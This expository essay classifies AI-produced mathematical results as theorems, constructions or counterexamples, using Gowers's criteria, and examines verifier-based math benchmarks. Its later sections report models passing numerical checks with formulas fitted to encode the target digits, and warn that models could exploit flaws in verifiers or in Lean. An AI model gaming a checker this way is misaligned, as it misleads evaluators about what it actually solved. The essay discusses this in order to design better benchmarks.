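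Gowers argues that rewriting a universal statement S as "there exists a proof of S" also describes research well. Someone trying to prove S is often asking what a proof could be like, more than why S is true. His example is Goldbach's conjecture. For about a century, mathematicians have had a convincing explanation of why it should hold, based on treating the primes as if they were random, and calculations agree with it. But they lack a technique for making the explanation rigorous.

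Proving a universal statement can also require this kind of search in a small proof, where the object to find is a stronger claim. Suppose we want to prove by induction that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² is less than 2 for every n. Knowing only that the sum is below 2 for one n doesn't show that it stays below 2 when the next term is added. But the stronger claim that the sum is at most 2 − 1/n does carry over from each n to the next, because 1/(n + 1)² is smaller than 1/n − 1/(n + 1).

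### Why the leading quantifier cannot determine a score

Suppose an AI system has proved ten theorems about whole numbers, each of the form "for every x there exists y", and a score counts universal and existence statements separately. Anyone can restate each theorem as "there exists a function f such that f(x) is a suitable y for every x", by letting f(x) be the smallest such y. The system's record would change from ten universal results to ten existence results, with no new idea in any of the proofs. If one kind scored higher, developers would state their theorems in that form.

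A scorer can't usefully sort solved problems by reducing each statement to its simplest equivalent form. Once someone has proved a statement, it follows from the same axioms that the statement is equivalent to 1 = 1, which has no quantifiers. Fermat's Last Theorem, Vinogradov's theorem and every other proved result would therefore end up in the same class.

If a result is classified by the problem's listed wording, the classification depends on how the person who listed the problem happened to phrase it. The odd covering problem is an existence statement on one list and a universal statement on another, so the same covering system would be called a counterexample only on the second list. Fixing the wording before anyone solves the problem prevents later changes and is a good way to determine what a solver has to prove, but the classification would still depend on the original phrasing.

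## Telling a theorem, an example and a counterexample apart

The wording of a statement can't separate theorems from counterexamples, so Gowers considers which part of the proof is difficult and what people believed before it was found. To tell a theorem from an example, he looks for the first "interesting" variable in the statement, skipping any earlier ones that cause no difficulty. If that variable comes with "for all", the result is a theorem, and if it comes with "there exists", it is an example. To be a counterexample as well, an example must refute something that people had good reason to believe.

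### Gluskin's theorem and the first interesting variable

Gowers illustrates the test for theorems with a result that Efim Gluskin proved in 1981 about normed spaces. A norm is a way of measuring the length of vectors, and its unit ball is the set of vectors of length at most 1. In the plane with ordinary length, the unit ball is a disk. If the length of a vector is instead the larger of its two coordinates, ignoring signs, the unit ball is a square.

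The Banach–Mazur distance measures how different two such spaces are. It is the smallest C for which some linear map fits one unit ball inside the other so that enlarging the fitted ball C times makes it cover the other. For the disk and the square the distance is √2, because a square of side 2 contains a disk of radius 1 and fits inside a disk of radius √2.

Gluskin asked how far apart two n-dimensional spaces can be. Fritz John had proved that every n-dimensional space is within √n of the ordinary Euclidean one. These distances multiply when you go from one space to another through a third, so no two spaces are more than √n · √n = n apart. But the familiar spaces are much closer than that. For example, the n-dimensional versions of the cube and the octahedron are at most √n apart whenever a Hadamard matrix of size n exists. The obvious map between them gives a factor of n, but sending the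 coordinate vectors to well-chosen corners of the cube brings it down to at most √n.

Gluskin showed that John's bound of n is nevertheless right, up to a constant:

there exists c > 0 such that, for every n, there exist n-dimensional normed spaces X and Y at distance at least cn.

He chose the spaces at random. He took the coordinate vectors, a few random unit vectors and the negatives of all these, and let the unit ball be the smallest convex set containing them. Two spaces chosen this way are very likely to be at least cn apart.

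Vinogradov's three-primes theorem has the same pattern of quantifiers as Gluskin's result, with N in place of c and the three primes in place of X and Y. Yet Gowers calls Vinogradov's result "unquestionably a theorem" and Gluskin's "unquestionably a counterexample, or at least an example".

He traces the difference to the role of n. Vinogradov's whole difficulty was making three primes add up to n. Gluskin could easily make X and Y n-dimensional, and the hard part was getting them far apart relative to their dimension. So the first interesting variable in Vinogradov's theorem is n, which follows "for every", while in Gluskin's it is the pair X, Y, which follows "there exist".

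The word "first" matters because Gluskin's theorem, written out in full, has another "for every" after X and Y. A distance of at least cn means that every linear map from X to Y distorts lengths by a factor of at least cn, so a proof has to deal with all those maps at once. Someone who classified the result by the variable that took the most pages might well call it a theorem. Gowers's test makes it an example because X and Y come earlier, and Gluskin had to think of suitable spaces before there were any maps to rule out.

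#### How much judgment the test needs

"Interesting" is hardly more precise than "what interests us", which Gowers considers too vague. His argument about Vinogradov also depends on guessing what Vinogradov was thinking, and two scorers could guess differently.

We can remove some of the guesswork by skipping any variable that only sets a threshold. If one N works in Vinogradov's theorem, every larger N works too, and if one c works in Gluskin's theorem, so does every smaller c. Choosing such a variable takes no skill unless the aim is to find the best possible value. The rule also covers thresholds introduced by "for every", such as "for every ε > 0", where only small values matter. However, it doesn't explain why we can skip n in Gluskin's theorem. Seeing why still requires knowing that dimensions are easy to match.

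A more serious objection is that two proofs of the same statement can differ in which part is difficult. This means the test classifies proofs rather than statements, so nobody can apply it to a problem that is still open. It is useful for describing what AI systems have done, but benchmark designers can't use it to label problems in advance.

### Five Erdős problems solved by GPT-6 Astra

Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures for their benchmark and published short accounts of the solutions, which makes the benchmark a good place to try the test. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, settled five of the conjectures in at least one attempt, disproving Problems 1 and 74 and proving Problems 126, 548 and 571. Adamczewski and Bloom sort these five only by whether they were proved or disproved. The classification by kind below applies Gowers's test, but he has not endorsed it, since he wrote his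 post before the solutions appeared.

#### Problem 1: distinct subset sums

In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, no two different subsets have the same sum. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has this property, and its largest element is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that one can't do much better than powers of 2:

there exists c > 0 such that every set of n positive whole numbers with distinct subset sums has a largest element of at least c · 2^n.

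The problem dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". Powers of 2 show that c can be at most 1/2, and the best previous construction, by Tom Bohman, lowered this to 0.22002. GPT-6 Astra proved that no c works:

for every ε > 0 there exists a set of n numbers with distinct subset sums whose largest element is at most ε · 2^n.

Here ε only sets a threshold, and the main task is to produce sets that meet it. The proof constructs larger and larger square matrices of fractions, with determinants that approach zero, and turns them into sets of whole numbers. This disproves the conjecture by construction, but the counterexample is an infinite sequence of sets, because any single set would still allow the conjecture to hold with a smaller c. In its current form, the proof gives no estimate of how large n has to be for a given ε.

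#### Problem 74: graphs that are almost bipartite

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. Its chromatic number is the fewest colors needed to color the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same color. A graph is bipartite if two colors are enough. A triangle needs three colors, but becomes bipartite when you delete an edge.

Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi asked whether a graph can be nearly bipartite in every finite part and still need infinitely many colors. They suspected that it can:

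for every function f that tends to infinity, however slowly, there exists a graph of infinite chromatic number in which deleting at most f(n) edges makes any n-vertex subgraph bipartite.

GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that

there exists a function f tending to infinity such that every graph meeting the condition has chromatic number at most 3.

Epoch AI writes that the model disproved Problem 74 "by finding a counterexample". This is right in the purely logical sense, because the conjecture fails for the function f. But f only sets a threshold, so if the conjecture fails for one function, it also fails for every smaller one that tends to infinity. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the argument appears to work for any f of about the size of log n / log log n.

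The hard part is coloring an arbitrary graph that meets the condition. The proof deletes a few edges at a time to remove longer and longer odd cycles, until the graph is bipartite and has a 2-coloring. It then restores the edges in reverse order and uses a third color for repairs, carefully controlling where that color appears. By Gowers's test, the disproof of Problem 74 is a theorem, because the model, like Vinogradov, had to handle every case that met a condition.

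#### Problems 126 and 548: two universal theorems

Take a finite set A of positive whole numbers and list the primes that divide a sum of two different members. For {1, 3, 5} the sums are 4, 6 and 8, so the primes are 2 and 3. In their first joint paper, Erdős and Paul Turán proved that a set of n numbers always gives at least a constant times log n primes. Problem 126 is the conjecture that the number of primes outgrows log n:

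for every K there exists n₀ such that every set of n ≥ n₀ numbers gives at least K · log n primes.

GPT-6 Astra proved the much stronger result that the number of primes is at least a constant times √n. It also found two other proofs that give weaker bounds, with n^(1/3) and n^(1/8) in place of √n. The thresholds K and n₀ don't count as interesting variables, so the first interesting variable is the set, and the result is a theorem.

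Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, states that any graph with n ≥ k vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k vertices, where a tree is a connected graph without cycles. The case k = 3 is easy. If a graph has more than n/2 edges, two of them must share a vertex, and those two form the only tree with three vertices.

The general proof is short. Suppose a graph has n vertices and m edges and contains no copy of some tree T with k vertices. Count the ways to put the vertices in order and then pick an edge from the first vertex to a later one. There are 2m · (n − 1)! ways, because you can choose any edge, decide which end comes first and arrange the other n − 1 vertices freely. Induction on the tree shows that, if T is missing, there are at most (k − 2) · n! ways. So 2m · (n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2) · n!, and therefore m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. The statement has "for every"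 in front of each variable, and proving it did not require producing an object.

#### Problem 571: a graph for every growth rate

For a graph G, let ex(n; G) be the largest number of edges that a graph on n vertices can have without containing a copy of G. If G is a cycle of length four, this number grows like n^(3/2). Erdős and Miklós Simonovits asked which other exponents occur, and Problem 571 is the conjecture that all rational ones in the possible range do:

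for every rational α with 1 ≤ α < 2 there exists a bipartite graph G such that ex(n; G) grows like n^α.

GPT-6 Astra proved this result, which looks like a construction because a solver has to find a graph for each exponent α. But the graph has to match α exactly, much as Vinogradov's primes had to add up to exactly n, so a strict reader of Gowers's explanation could call α the first interesting variable and the result a theorem. Construction still seems the better label, because the question is which growth rates occur and a suitable graph settles it for each rate, whereas hardly anyone wants Vinogradov's three primes for their own sake. The classification is provisional, since Bloom considers this the most difficult of the five proofs and expects a proper human understanding of it to take some time.

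#### Direction and kind compared

| | Theorem (the work covers every object) | Construction (the work produces an object) |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | **126:** for every K there exists n₀ such that, for every set of n ≥ n₀ numbers, there are at least K · log n primes. **548:** for every tree T with k vertices and every graph with n ≥ k vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges, the graph contains T | **571:** for every rational α with 1 ≤ α < 2 there exists a bipartite graph G such that ex(n; G) grows like n^α |
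| Disproved | **74:** there exists f tending to infinity such that, for every graph meeting the condition, three colors are enough | **1:** for every ε > 0 there exists a set of n numbers with distinct subset sums and largest element at most ε · 2^n |

Of the five results, three are proofs and two are disproofs. Three are also theorems and two are constructions, but the two groupings don't match, because one disproof is a theorem and one proof is a construction. Treating every disproof as a construction would therefore give the right totals but misclassify two results. The leading quantifier is an even worse guide. Only the statement for Problem 74 begins with "there exists", and it is a theorem, while both constructions begin with "for every".

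### VP ≠ VNP and a faster algorithm for 3SUM

Two results from late 2026 show how the test works in theoretical computer science, where many open problems ask whether a fast method exists.

The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices too, the formula for the permanent is the formula for the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. The permanent seems to be far harder to calculate. One can calculate the determinant of an n × n matrix with a number of additions and multiplications that grows polynomially with n, but nobody has found a way to do that for the permanent.

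In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant defined two classes of polynomial families. VP contains the families that can be computed with polynomially many additions and multiplications, and VNP contains VP and also includes the permanent. The conjecture VP ≠ VNP is an existence statement, since it means some family in VNP is not in VP. Scott Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of the conjecture on November 23.

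This existence statement did not need a new witness. Valiant had shown that if any family in VNP lies outside VP, the permanent does. What nobody had proved was that

for every polynomial p there exists n such that no circuit with at most p(n) operations computes the n × n permanent,

where a circuit is a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. The polynomial p sets a bar, and the difficulty lies in ruling out every circuit below it, so VP ≠ VNP is a theorem. In August OpenAI had announced a weaker result of the same kind. It showed that arithmetic formulas for the permanent, which are circuits that can't reuse intermediate results, need a size of at least about n⁴/log n. That rules out every formula below one particular size, while VP ≠ VNP rules out every polynomial size.

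The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. Trying every triple takes about n³ steps, and a method that sorts the list first takes about n². The 3SUM hypothesis is the universal statement that, for every δ > 0, no algorithm solves the problem in about n^(2 − δ) steps.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes the 3SUM hypothesis with an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. It also refutes a similar hypothesis about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, by lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

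The improvement for 3SUM is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, n² is less than 2% larger than n^1.9992, so the new method would hardly help in practice. But it still refutes the hypothesis, which ruled out any improvement in the exponent, however small. The result is a construction because it proves that an algorithm exists. The algorithm has to be correct for every list, but that "for every" comes after the algorithm in the statement, as the linear maps come after Gluskin's spaces.

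It is also a counterexample in Gowers's sense. Computer scientists had treated the 3SUM hypothesis as a standard assumption and used it to argue that many other problems have no faster algorithms. They could have done this without believing the hypothesis, but people rarely base so much work on an assumption they expect to be false.

### When an example is also a counterexample

Gowers introduces the condition about belief with an easy case. A space is separable if some list of its points, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, comes arbitrarily close to every point. Many of the standard infinite-dimensional spaces are separable, but the space of all bounded sequences is not. Logically, it is a counterexample to the claim that all such spaces are separable. Gowers would just call it a basic example of a non-separable space, because nobody had a particular reason to believe the claim and the example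 is not hard to find. He considers the first reason more important.

Mathematicians can also lose belief in a conjecture after many failed attempts to prove it. They may begin to feel that it has no particular reason to be true, even if nobody can find a counterexample. If someone later finds one, it surprises them less.

#### The non-sofic group

A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate every finite part of its multiplication table to any desired accuracy (Rényi Institute, 2026). Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and for 27 years nobody knew whether every group was sofic. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced what SiliconANGLE (2026) calls an explicit construction of a group that isn't sofic. The proof relies on two earlier results by Gábor Kun, one of them joint with Andreas Thom.

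Gowers thinks this is an example and not a counterexample, because mathematicians had already proposed several ways to construct a non-sofic group and he doubts that many experts, if any, strongly believed that all groups were sofic. Published papers support his claim about the proposals. *Soficity and variations on Higman's group*, by Kassabov, Kuperberg and Riley, describes Higman's group as a candidate for a non-sofic group. *Conditional Non-Soficity of p-adic Deligne Extensions* (2024) splits the proof that certain groups are non-sofic into two steps, one of which other mathematicians had already completed. These papers show that some people were looking for a non-sofic group, but not how many others expected the search to fail.

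OpenAI's wording varies. Its announcement describes "a construction establishing the existence of non-sofic groups", while Gowers points out that the relevant part of its paper is titled "A counterexample to the soficity conjecture". Weisstein's entry *Soficity Conjecture* in the online encyclopedia MathWorld lists the revised chapter as "Nonsofic Groups Exist". The same bibliography includes an October paper by Sandhu and Thom, "An Example of a Non-Sofic Hyperbolic Group". The conjecture had already been refuted by then, so "example" was the only natural word.

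The non-sofic group also shows why the classification of a result can depend on its proof. If OpenAI had proved that Higman's group is not sofic, it would still have established that a non-sofic group exists, but with a witness that everyone already had in mind, like the permanent in VP ≠ VNP. All the work would have gone into showing that this group cannot be approximated, so the result would have been a theorem.

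#### The multicolor Ramsey bound

If we join every pair of n points with a line and color each line with one of k colors, some triangle must have all three sides the same color once n is large enough. R(k) is the smallest n for which this always happens, and R(2) is 6. The question was whether R(k) grows exponentially, meaning that it stays below C^k for some fixed C, or faster.

Before August 2026 both answers were possible. *Multi-color Ramsey number for triangles*, on the mathematician Fan Chung's website, gives the range for the limit of R(k)^(1/k) as between about 3.17 and infinity. OpenAI proved that the growth is faster than exponential:

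for every C there exist a number k and a coloring of more than C^k points with k colors that has no one-colored triangle.

This is clearly a construction, since C only sets a threshold. Whether it is also a counterexample depends on what people believed beforehand. According to Gowers, quite a lot of people believed that the growth was exponential, and for them it was a counterexample. He had been more neutral, partly because of his earlier work on the problem.

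Gowers had worked on the equivalent question of how many triangle-free graphs are needed to cover all the lines between n points. Each graph corresponds to one color. Bipartite graphs contain no triangles, and log₂ n of them are enough, because each one can split every remaining group of points in half. The ten lines between five points can be divided into two cycles of length five, neither of which contains a triangle, so two graphs can split every group into five parts, while two bipartite graphs give only four. This reduces the number of graphs to about 2 · log₅ n. For 25 points, it takes four graphs instead of five. Gowers then looked for coverings that use far fewer than log n graphs, which exist if and only if the growth is faster than exponential. OpenAI's result was therefore an example of something he had weakly expected.

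If a score gave extra credit for counterexamples, someone would have to decide whether Gowers's expectations counted for more than those of his colleagues.

#### A belief that nobody remembers

An older Ramsey result shows how the label can fall out of use. Let r(k) be the smallest number of points such that, however the lines between every pair are colored with two colors, some k points are joined only by lines of one color. In 1935 Erdős and George Szekeres proved that r(k) is at most 4^k. Wigderson (2026) recounts that mathematicians believed for about a decade that r(k) grew more slowly than exponentially, until Erdős disproved this in 1947.

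His argument is short. He colors each line between N points by flipping a coin. A given group of k points has all its lines in one color with probability 2 · 2^(−k(k − 1)/2), and there are at most N^k/k! such groups. If N is at most 2^(k/2), the expected number of one-colored groups is therefore at most 2^(1 + k/2)/k!, which is less than 1 for every k ≥ 3. Some coloring must then have none, so r(k) is greater than 2^(k/2).

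The proof needs one good coloring for each k, just as Gluskin needed one good pair of spaces for each dimension, and the result refuted a common belief. By Gowers's criteria, it was a counterexample. Wigderson nevertheless states it as a theorem, because mathematicians use that word for whatever they prove and few people now remember the belief it refuted. A paper's title and headings are therefore poor evidence of what kind of result it contains.

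### Records of what mathematicians believed

The condition about belief would be easier to apply if someone had recorded experts' opinions before the answer was known. Otherwise people have to rely on memory, and many will believe they had suspected the right answer.

Erdős's prizes look like such a record, because he sometimes offered different amounts for a proof and a disproof. The clearest case is in *Problems and results in combinatorial analysis and graph theory* (1988), where Erdős offered $100 for a proof that r(k)^(1/k) approaches a limit and $10,000 for a disproof. He added that he was "of course sure" that the limit exists, so he would clearly have considered a disproof a counterexample.

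In other cases the amounts are harder to interpret. For Problem 74, Prime Reboot, a website that reproduces entries from Bloom's, lists $500 for a proof and $250 for a counterexample, while *Almost-bipartite graphs with infinite chromatic number*, on Fan Chung's website, lists a single prize of $250. *The Erdös–Gyárfás conjecture*, also on Fan Chung's website, lists $100 for a proof and $50 for a counterexample to the conjecture that a graph must contain a cycle whose length is a power of 2 if each vertex has at least three edges. In an early paper, Erdős offered $300 for a proof or a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model refuted in May 2026.

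| Conjecture | Prize for a proof | Prize for a disproof | What Erdős expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(k)^(1/k) approaches a limit | $100 | $10,000 | Certainly true |
| Problem 74 | $500 | $250 | True |
| Cycles whose length is a power of 2 | $100 | $50 | Almost surely false |
| Unit distances | $300 | $300 | Probably true |

Erdős expected three of these four conjectures to be true. For those three, the prize for a disproof was a hundred times the prize for a proof, half of it, and equal to it, so no simple rule lets us infer his beliefs from the amounts. Equal prizes don't indicate a neutral view, so we can infer little about how much a disproof of Problem 1 would have surprised him from the $500 he offered for "a proof or a disproof" in *Some of my favourite problems in number theory, combinatorics, and geometry*. The better evidence is that he made the conjecture himself and that, for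 decades, people who looked for sets with smaller numbers improved only the constant.

Some prizes probably reflect how much effort Erdős thought an answer would take. ProofWiki's *Do Odd Weird Numbers Exist?* records that in 1971 he offered $10 for an odd weird number and $25 for a proof that none exist. A number is weird if its proper divisors add up to more than the number, but no selection of them adds up to exactly that number. A lucky search might find an example, while a proof would have to cover every odd number.

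Prize amounts could also change. Erdős and Simonovits conjectured that, for a bipartite graph H, ex(n; H) grows no faster than n^(3/2) exactly when every subgraph of H has a vertex with at most two edges. According to Prime Reboot's *Problem #113*, Erdős first offered $250 for a proof and $100 for a counterexample, then raised the counterexample prize to $500. Janzer (2021), in *Disproof of a conjecture of Erdős and Simonovits on the Turán number*, disproved the conjecture by finding graphs in which every vertex has three edges and the growth rate is barely above n^(4/3). Someone using the prizes to judge whether this result was surprising would reach opposite conclusions from the earlier and later offers.

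It can be unclear whether a prize covers both possible answers. For the multicolor Ramsey numbers, Fan Chung's website lists $100 for deciding whether the limit of R(k)^(1/k) is "finite or not", which favors neither answer. Prime Reboot's *Problem #183* lists $100 for showing that the limit is finite, which suggests that Erdős expected exponential growth. OpenAI's result answers the first version and refutes the expected answer in the second.

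Polls avoid some of these problems because they measure belief directly and include more than one person. William Gasarch polled computer scientists about P versus NP in 2002, 2012 and 2019, and each time most respondents expected P and NP to be different. If someone found a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem, it would be easy to show that the result contradicted what most experts had believed. The percentages are only a rough guide because the respondents chose to take part. Few open problems are famous enough for a poll this size.

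For a benchmark, a much smaller poll would be enough. Whoever selects the problems could ask a few specialists how likely each conjecture is to be true, and publish their answers before any AI system attempts the problems. Epoch AI's estimate of how many problems in its other benchmark have no solution is a similar record, but it covers only the set as a whole, not individual problems. If Bloom had published a probability for each of his 68 conjectures in August, readers could now see how surprising the disproofs of Problems 1 and 74 were.

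## Benchmarks that check an object

A program can often check a mathematical construction without knowing how anyone found it, which gives constructions a practical advantage over theorems. A benchmark can therefore grade answers to unsolved problems, as long as it asks for objects that are hard to find but easy to check. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference in difficulty the generator–verifier gap. The paper's benchmark, HorizonMath, and Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems both depend on it.

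### Checking a Hadamard matrix

The Hadamard matrix of order 668, which Epoch AI provisionally credited to AI in August, shows how wide the gap can be. A verifier for it needs three steps:

1. Confirm that the submission has 668 rows with 668 entries each.
2. Confirm that every entry is 1 or −1.
3. For every pair of rows, multiply the entries in matching positions and add up the products. The sum must be 0, which means that the rows agree in exactly half of their positions.

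A matrix of order 4 has the rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying the two middle rows entry by entry gives 1, −1, −1 and 1, which add up to 0. The other five pairs of rows also give 0, so the matrix passes.

A matrix of order 668 has 222,778 pairs of rows, and comparing them takes about 149 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. But there are 2^446,224 ways to fill in the matrix, a number with more than 134,000 digits, so nobody could find a valid one by trying them all.

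The verifier checks only whether a submitted matrix is a Hadamard matrix of order 668. A proof that Hadamard matrices exist for every multiple of four would be a far greater achievement, but if it didn't produce a matrix of that order, the verifier would have nothing to check.

### How Epoch AI builds its verifiers

Mathematicians propose the problems for FrontierMath: Open Problems, and an editorial board of three (Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik) reviews them. For the pilot, Epoch AI asked contributors how many people had seriously tried each problem, and the answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. It also asked how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of solving it. The answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, though the contributors warned that these estimates might be no better than noise.

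According to a call for problems on the mathematics website 3Blue1Brown, Epoch AI pays contributors to produce a write-up of a problem's history, a verifier with test cases, a precise prompt and a short survey. The pay depends mostly on how complex the verifier is. Some verifiers only substitute whole numbers into an equation, while others need specialized mathematical software.

Open problems have no known correct answers on which to test a verifier, so Epoch AI tests it on variants with known solutions. For the Hadamard problem, a suitable variant would be order 664, for which mathematicians already had a matrix. The variants also show whether a model understands the instructions. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve the variants. On the open problems, they sometimes tried numerical optimization where a new idea was probably necessary, and sometimes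 recognized that the problem was open and gave up.

Under the rules from July, a model gets four attempts at each problem. It can write up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt and use Python, a command line and web search. If the verifier accepts an answer, Epoch AI notes this on the problem's page but adds the problem to its headline total only after a mathematician confirms the solution. Litt explains in the Epoch AI commentary that this is necessary because a verifier may test something weaker than the real problem, or have a flaw that a model can exploit.

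Epoch AI keeps the verifiers private and sells access to them. OpenAI is the only buyer so far, and buyers must report any success. Each extra submission is another chance for a wrong answer to pass by accident, unless the verifier is as exact as the one for Hadamard matrices, which never accepts a wrong answer.

### HorizonMath's three kinds of problem

HorizonMath has 113 problems and publishes its verifiers, so anyone can rerun the tests. Wang and colleagues had AI agents compile a long list of candidates from the literature, which human experts then narrowed down. Ten of the problems already have solutions and serve as calibration. The benchmark asks for three kinds of answer:

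- **Closed forms:** an exact formula for a number that the problem defines in some other way, such as by an integral.
- **Improvements on a record:** an object that is better than the best published one. One problem asks for seven rows of six whole numbers, each row starting at 0 and increasing, so that no difference between two numbers in the same row occurs twice anywhere. The largest number in the best published example is 112, so a solution must use only numbers up to 111.
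- **New objects:** something nobody has found, such as three mutually orthogonal Latin squares of order 10.

A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 × 10 grid in which every digit appears once in each row and each column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces every ordered pair of digits exactly once. Given three squares, the verifier checks the rows and columns of each. Then, for every two squares, it lists the 100 ordered pairs of digits and looks for repeats.

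Nobody knows whether three such squares exist, but Wang and colleagues put this problem in the easiest of their three tiers of unsolved problems, which they describe as likely solvable with known techniques or near-term capabilities. The record problem could also be impossible. Its seven rows contain 105 differences, which must all be distinct, so the largest number has to be at least 105. But if the true minimum is 112, every submission will fail, and the verifier's results will never show that the problem is impossible.

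### Finite evidence for general claims

Some problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number n, which no program can test case by case. For these, Epoch AI asks for an algorithm that takes n and returns the construction for that n. The verifier runs the algorithm on values of n that have no known construction and are too large for a search to succeed. Passing is strong evidence that the algorithm works in general, though it could still fail for an untested n.

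Epoch AI also allows verifiers that rely on mathematicians' beliefs about what is impossible. Its example checks whether a program can factor integers above a certain size within a time limit. Experts think this would take a general breakthrough, so a program that did it would almost certainly contain something interesting, though a few fast factorizations don't prove a theorem.

Occasionally a finite object does prove a general claim, because someone has already proved a theorem that connects the two. One HorizonMath problem concerns r(k), the two-color Ramsey number that Erdős and Szekeres showed is at most 4^k. The task is to replace 4 with a smaller number c, so that r(k) grows no faster than roughly c^k. In 2024 Gupta, Ndiaye, Norin and Wei proved that a value of c is valid whenever certain functions satisfy a list of inequalities. The solver submits a polynomial p and two step functions,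 and the resulting bound is

c = 4 · e^(p(1)/e).

GPT-5.4 Pro submitted p(x) = −0.25x + 0.033x² + 0.08x³ − 0.0778x⁵. This gives p(1) = −0.2148 and c ≈ 3.696, compared with a best published value of about 3.799. The verifier confirms the inequalities on many small intervals and treats values near zero separately, so the submission serves as a witness for a universal statement. This works only because people had already built the framework, and the model contributed better functions within it.

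For closed forms, the evidence is usually only numerical. HorizonMath calculates the number to high precision and accepts a formula that agrees to 20 digits, or fewer if the reference value is less precise. In one problem, an integral from a physics calculation has the value 1.77425…, and GPT-5.4 Pro found the formula

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is a function that extends factorials to fractions. The two agree to 140 digits, and Wang and colleagues also give a derivation.

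Without a derivation, even a very close numerical match can mislead. The integral of cos(2x) · cos(x) · cos(x/2) · cos(x/3) · … from 0 to infinity is not equal to π/8, but the two agree to more than 40 digits, so a 20-digit test would accept π/8. Wang and colleagues therefore treat formulas that pass as strong conjectures until someone proves them, and Adamczewski and Bloom count this uncertainty among the format's weaknesses.

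### Answers that only encode the digits

A more common problem is a formula that stores the digits of the target without explaining them. Anyone can calculate the integral above to 20 digits and write the result as an integer over a power of ten. This fraction is exact and finite, but it is worthless as an answer. HorizonMath's prompts show at most five significant figures to discourage this, but they also define the number, so a model can calculate more digits.

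Models can also hide the digits in a formula's coefficients, so a match is good evidence only when the formula is simple. Four adjustable whole numbers with up to five digits each allow about 10^20 combinations, so at least one will probably match 20 digits by luck. If there are only a million simple formulas to choose from, the chance that any of them matches 20 digits by luck is about 1 in 10^14.

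HorizonMath uses a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, to reject formulas that look fitted to the target number and code that approximates it by numerical integration, root-finding or a truncated series. One rejected answer added π/104 to the value of a special function, and another used the coefficients 11/146 and 1/1,813,961, though both had passed the numerical test.

This filter greatly lowers the scores. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, HorizonMath accepted 10 of its answers and rejected another 50 that had matched numerically. Under the numerical test alone, it would have scored 53% instead of 9%.

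The filter can also reject true formulas because they look fitted. John Machin's formula of 1706, π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239), is exact, although 239 looks like a number someone chose to make the digits agree. HorizonMath still needs a rule like this as long as it doesn't require proofs.

### What the format leaves out

Epoch AI would have preferred a random sample of all unsolved problems, but few can be solved by producing an object that a program can check. It excluded disproving the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians didn't expect a disproof to exist. Romik points out that a program could at least have checked a disproof, but not a proof. The November 2026 proof would therefore earn nothing on the benchmark.

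According to Leech and colleagues, 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release (21%) are counterexamples, and most of the results are general proofs. A benchmark that accepts only objects would therefore have excluded most of the release, and a program might not be able to check all 78 counterexamples.

Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be especially suited to the remaining problems, which tend to be concrete and come mostly from combinatorics and number theory. Progress on them may not carry over to work such as building a new theory. Bloom writes that if AI solved every problem in the benchmark, it would have reached or passed the research frontier in many areas, but only "for a certain type of question".

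Asking for an object instead of a proof in Lean has the advantage of separating mathematical ability from skill at writing formal proofs, since a model can find the object by any method without formalizing its reasoning. Epoch AI also wanted to include problems that are hard to state in Lean, and worried that models might exploit bugs in Lean.

Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of its 50 problems, or 5 to 20, have no acceptable solution. For the pilot, it looked for problems that their contributors considered at least 80% likely to be solvable, but many contributors were very unsure about probabilities between 50% and 80%. As Litt notes, nobody will ever know when the benchmark is saturated. If AI systems solve 35 problems and then make no progress for a year, the other 15 may be very hard or impossible.

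### Problems that Epoch AI removed

Good verifiable problems are difficult to write. By mid-September 2026, Epoch AI's change log listed five problems removed for reasons other than a new solution.

| Date (2026) | Problem | Reason for removal |
|---|---|---|
| March 5 | A problem that has an AI-generated solution | No solution would be publishable in its own right |
| July 31 | Find a surface with many singular points | The verifier could miss correct solutions |
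| July 31 | Find an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number 1 | The verifier could miss correct solutions |
| July 31 | Construct certain large hypergraphs | In hindsight, the problem was not notable enough |
| Between August 12 and September 16 | Find a counterexample involving stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients, which come from the algebra of symmetry | Any counterexample might be too large to check |

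Epoch AI had first tried to repair the surface problem. In June it changed the prompt because the verifier could not yet handle one of the methods the prompt described. Epoch AI did not explain exactly what was wrong with the verifier for the knot problem, but a correct algorithm might fail this kind of test because it is too slow to finish on any test knot.

It is harder to notice when the verifier rejects a correct answer than when it accepts a wrong one, because a mathematician reviews every accepted answer before it counts. A rejected correct answer looks like any other failure. Testing the verifier on solved variants of the problem helps catch these errors only if the solution to the open problem resembles the known solutions, and a solution with a new idea may not.

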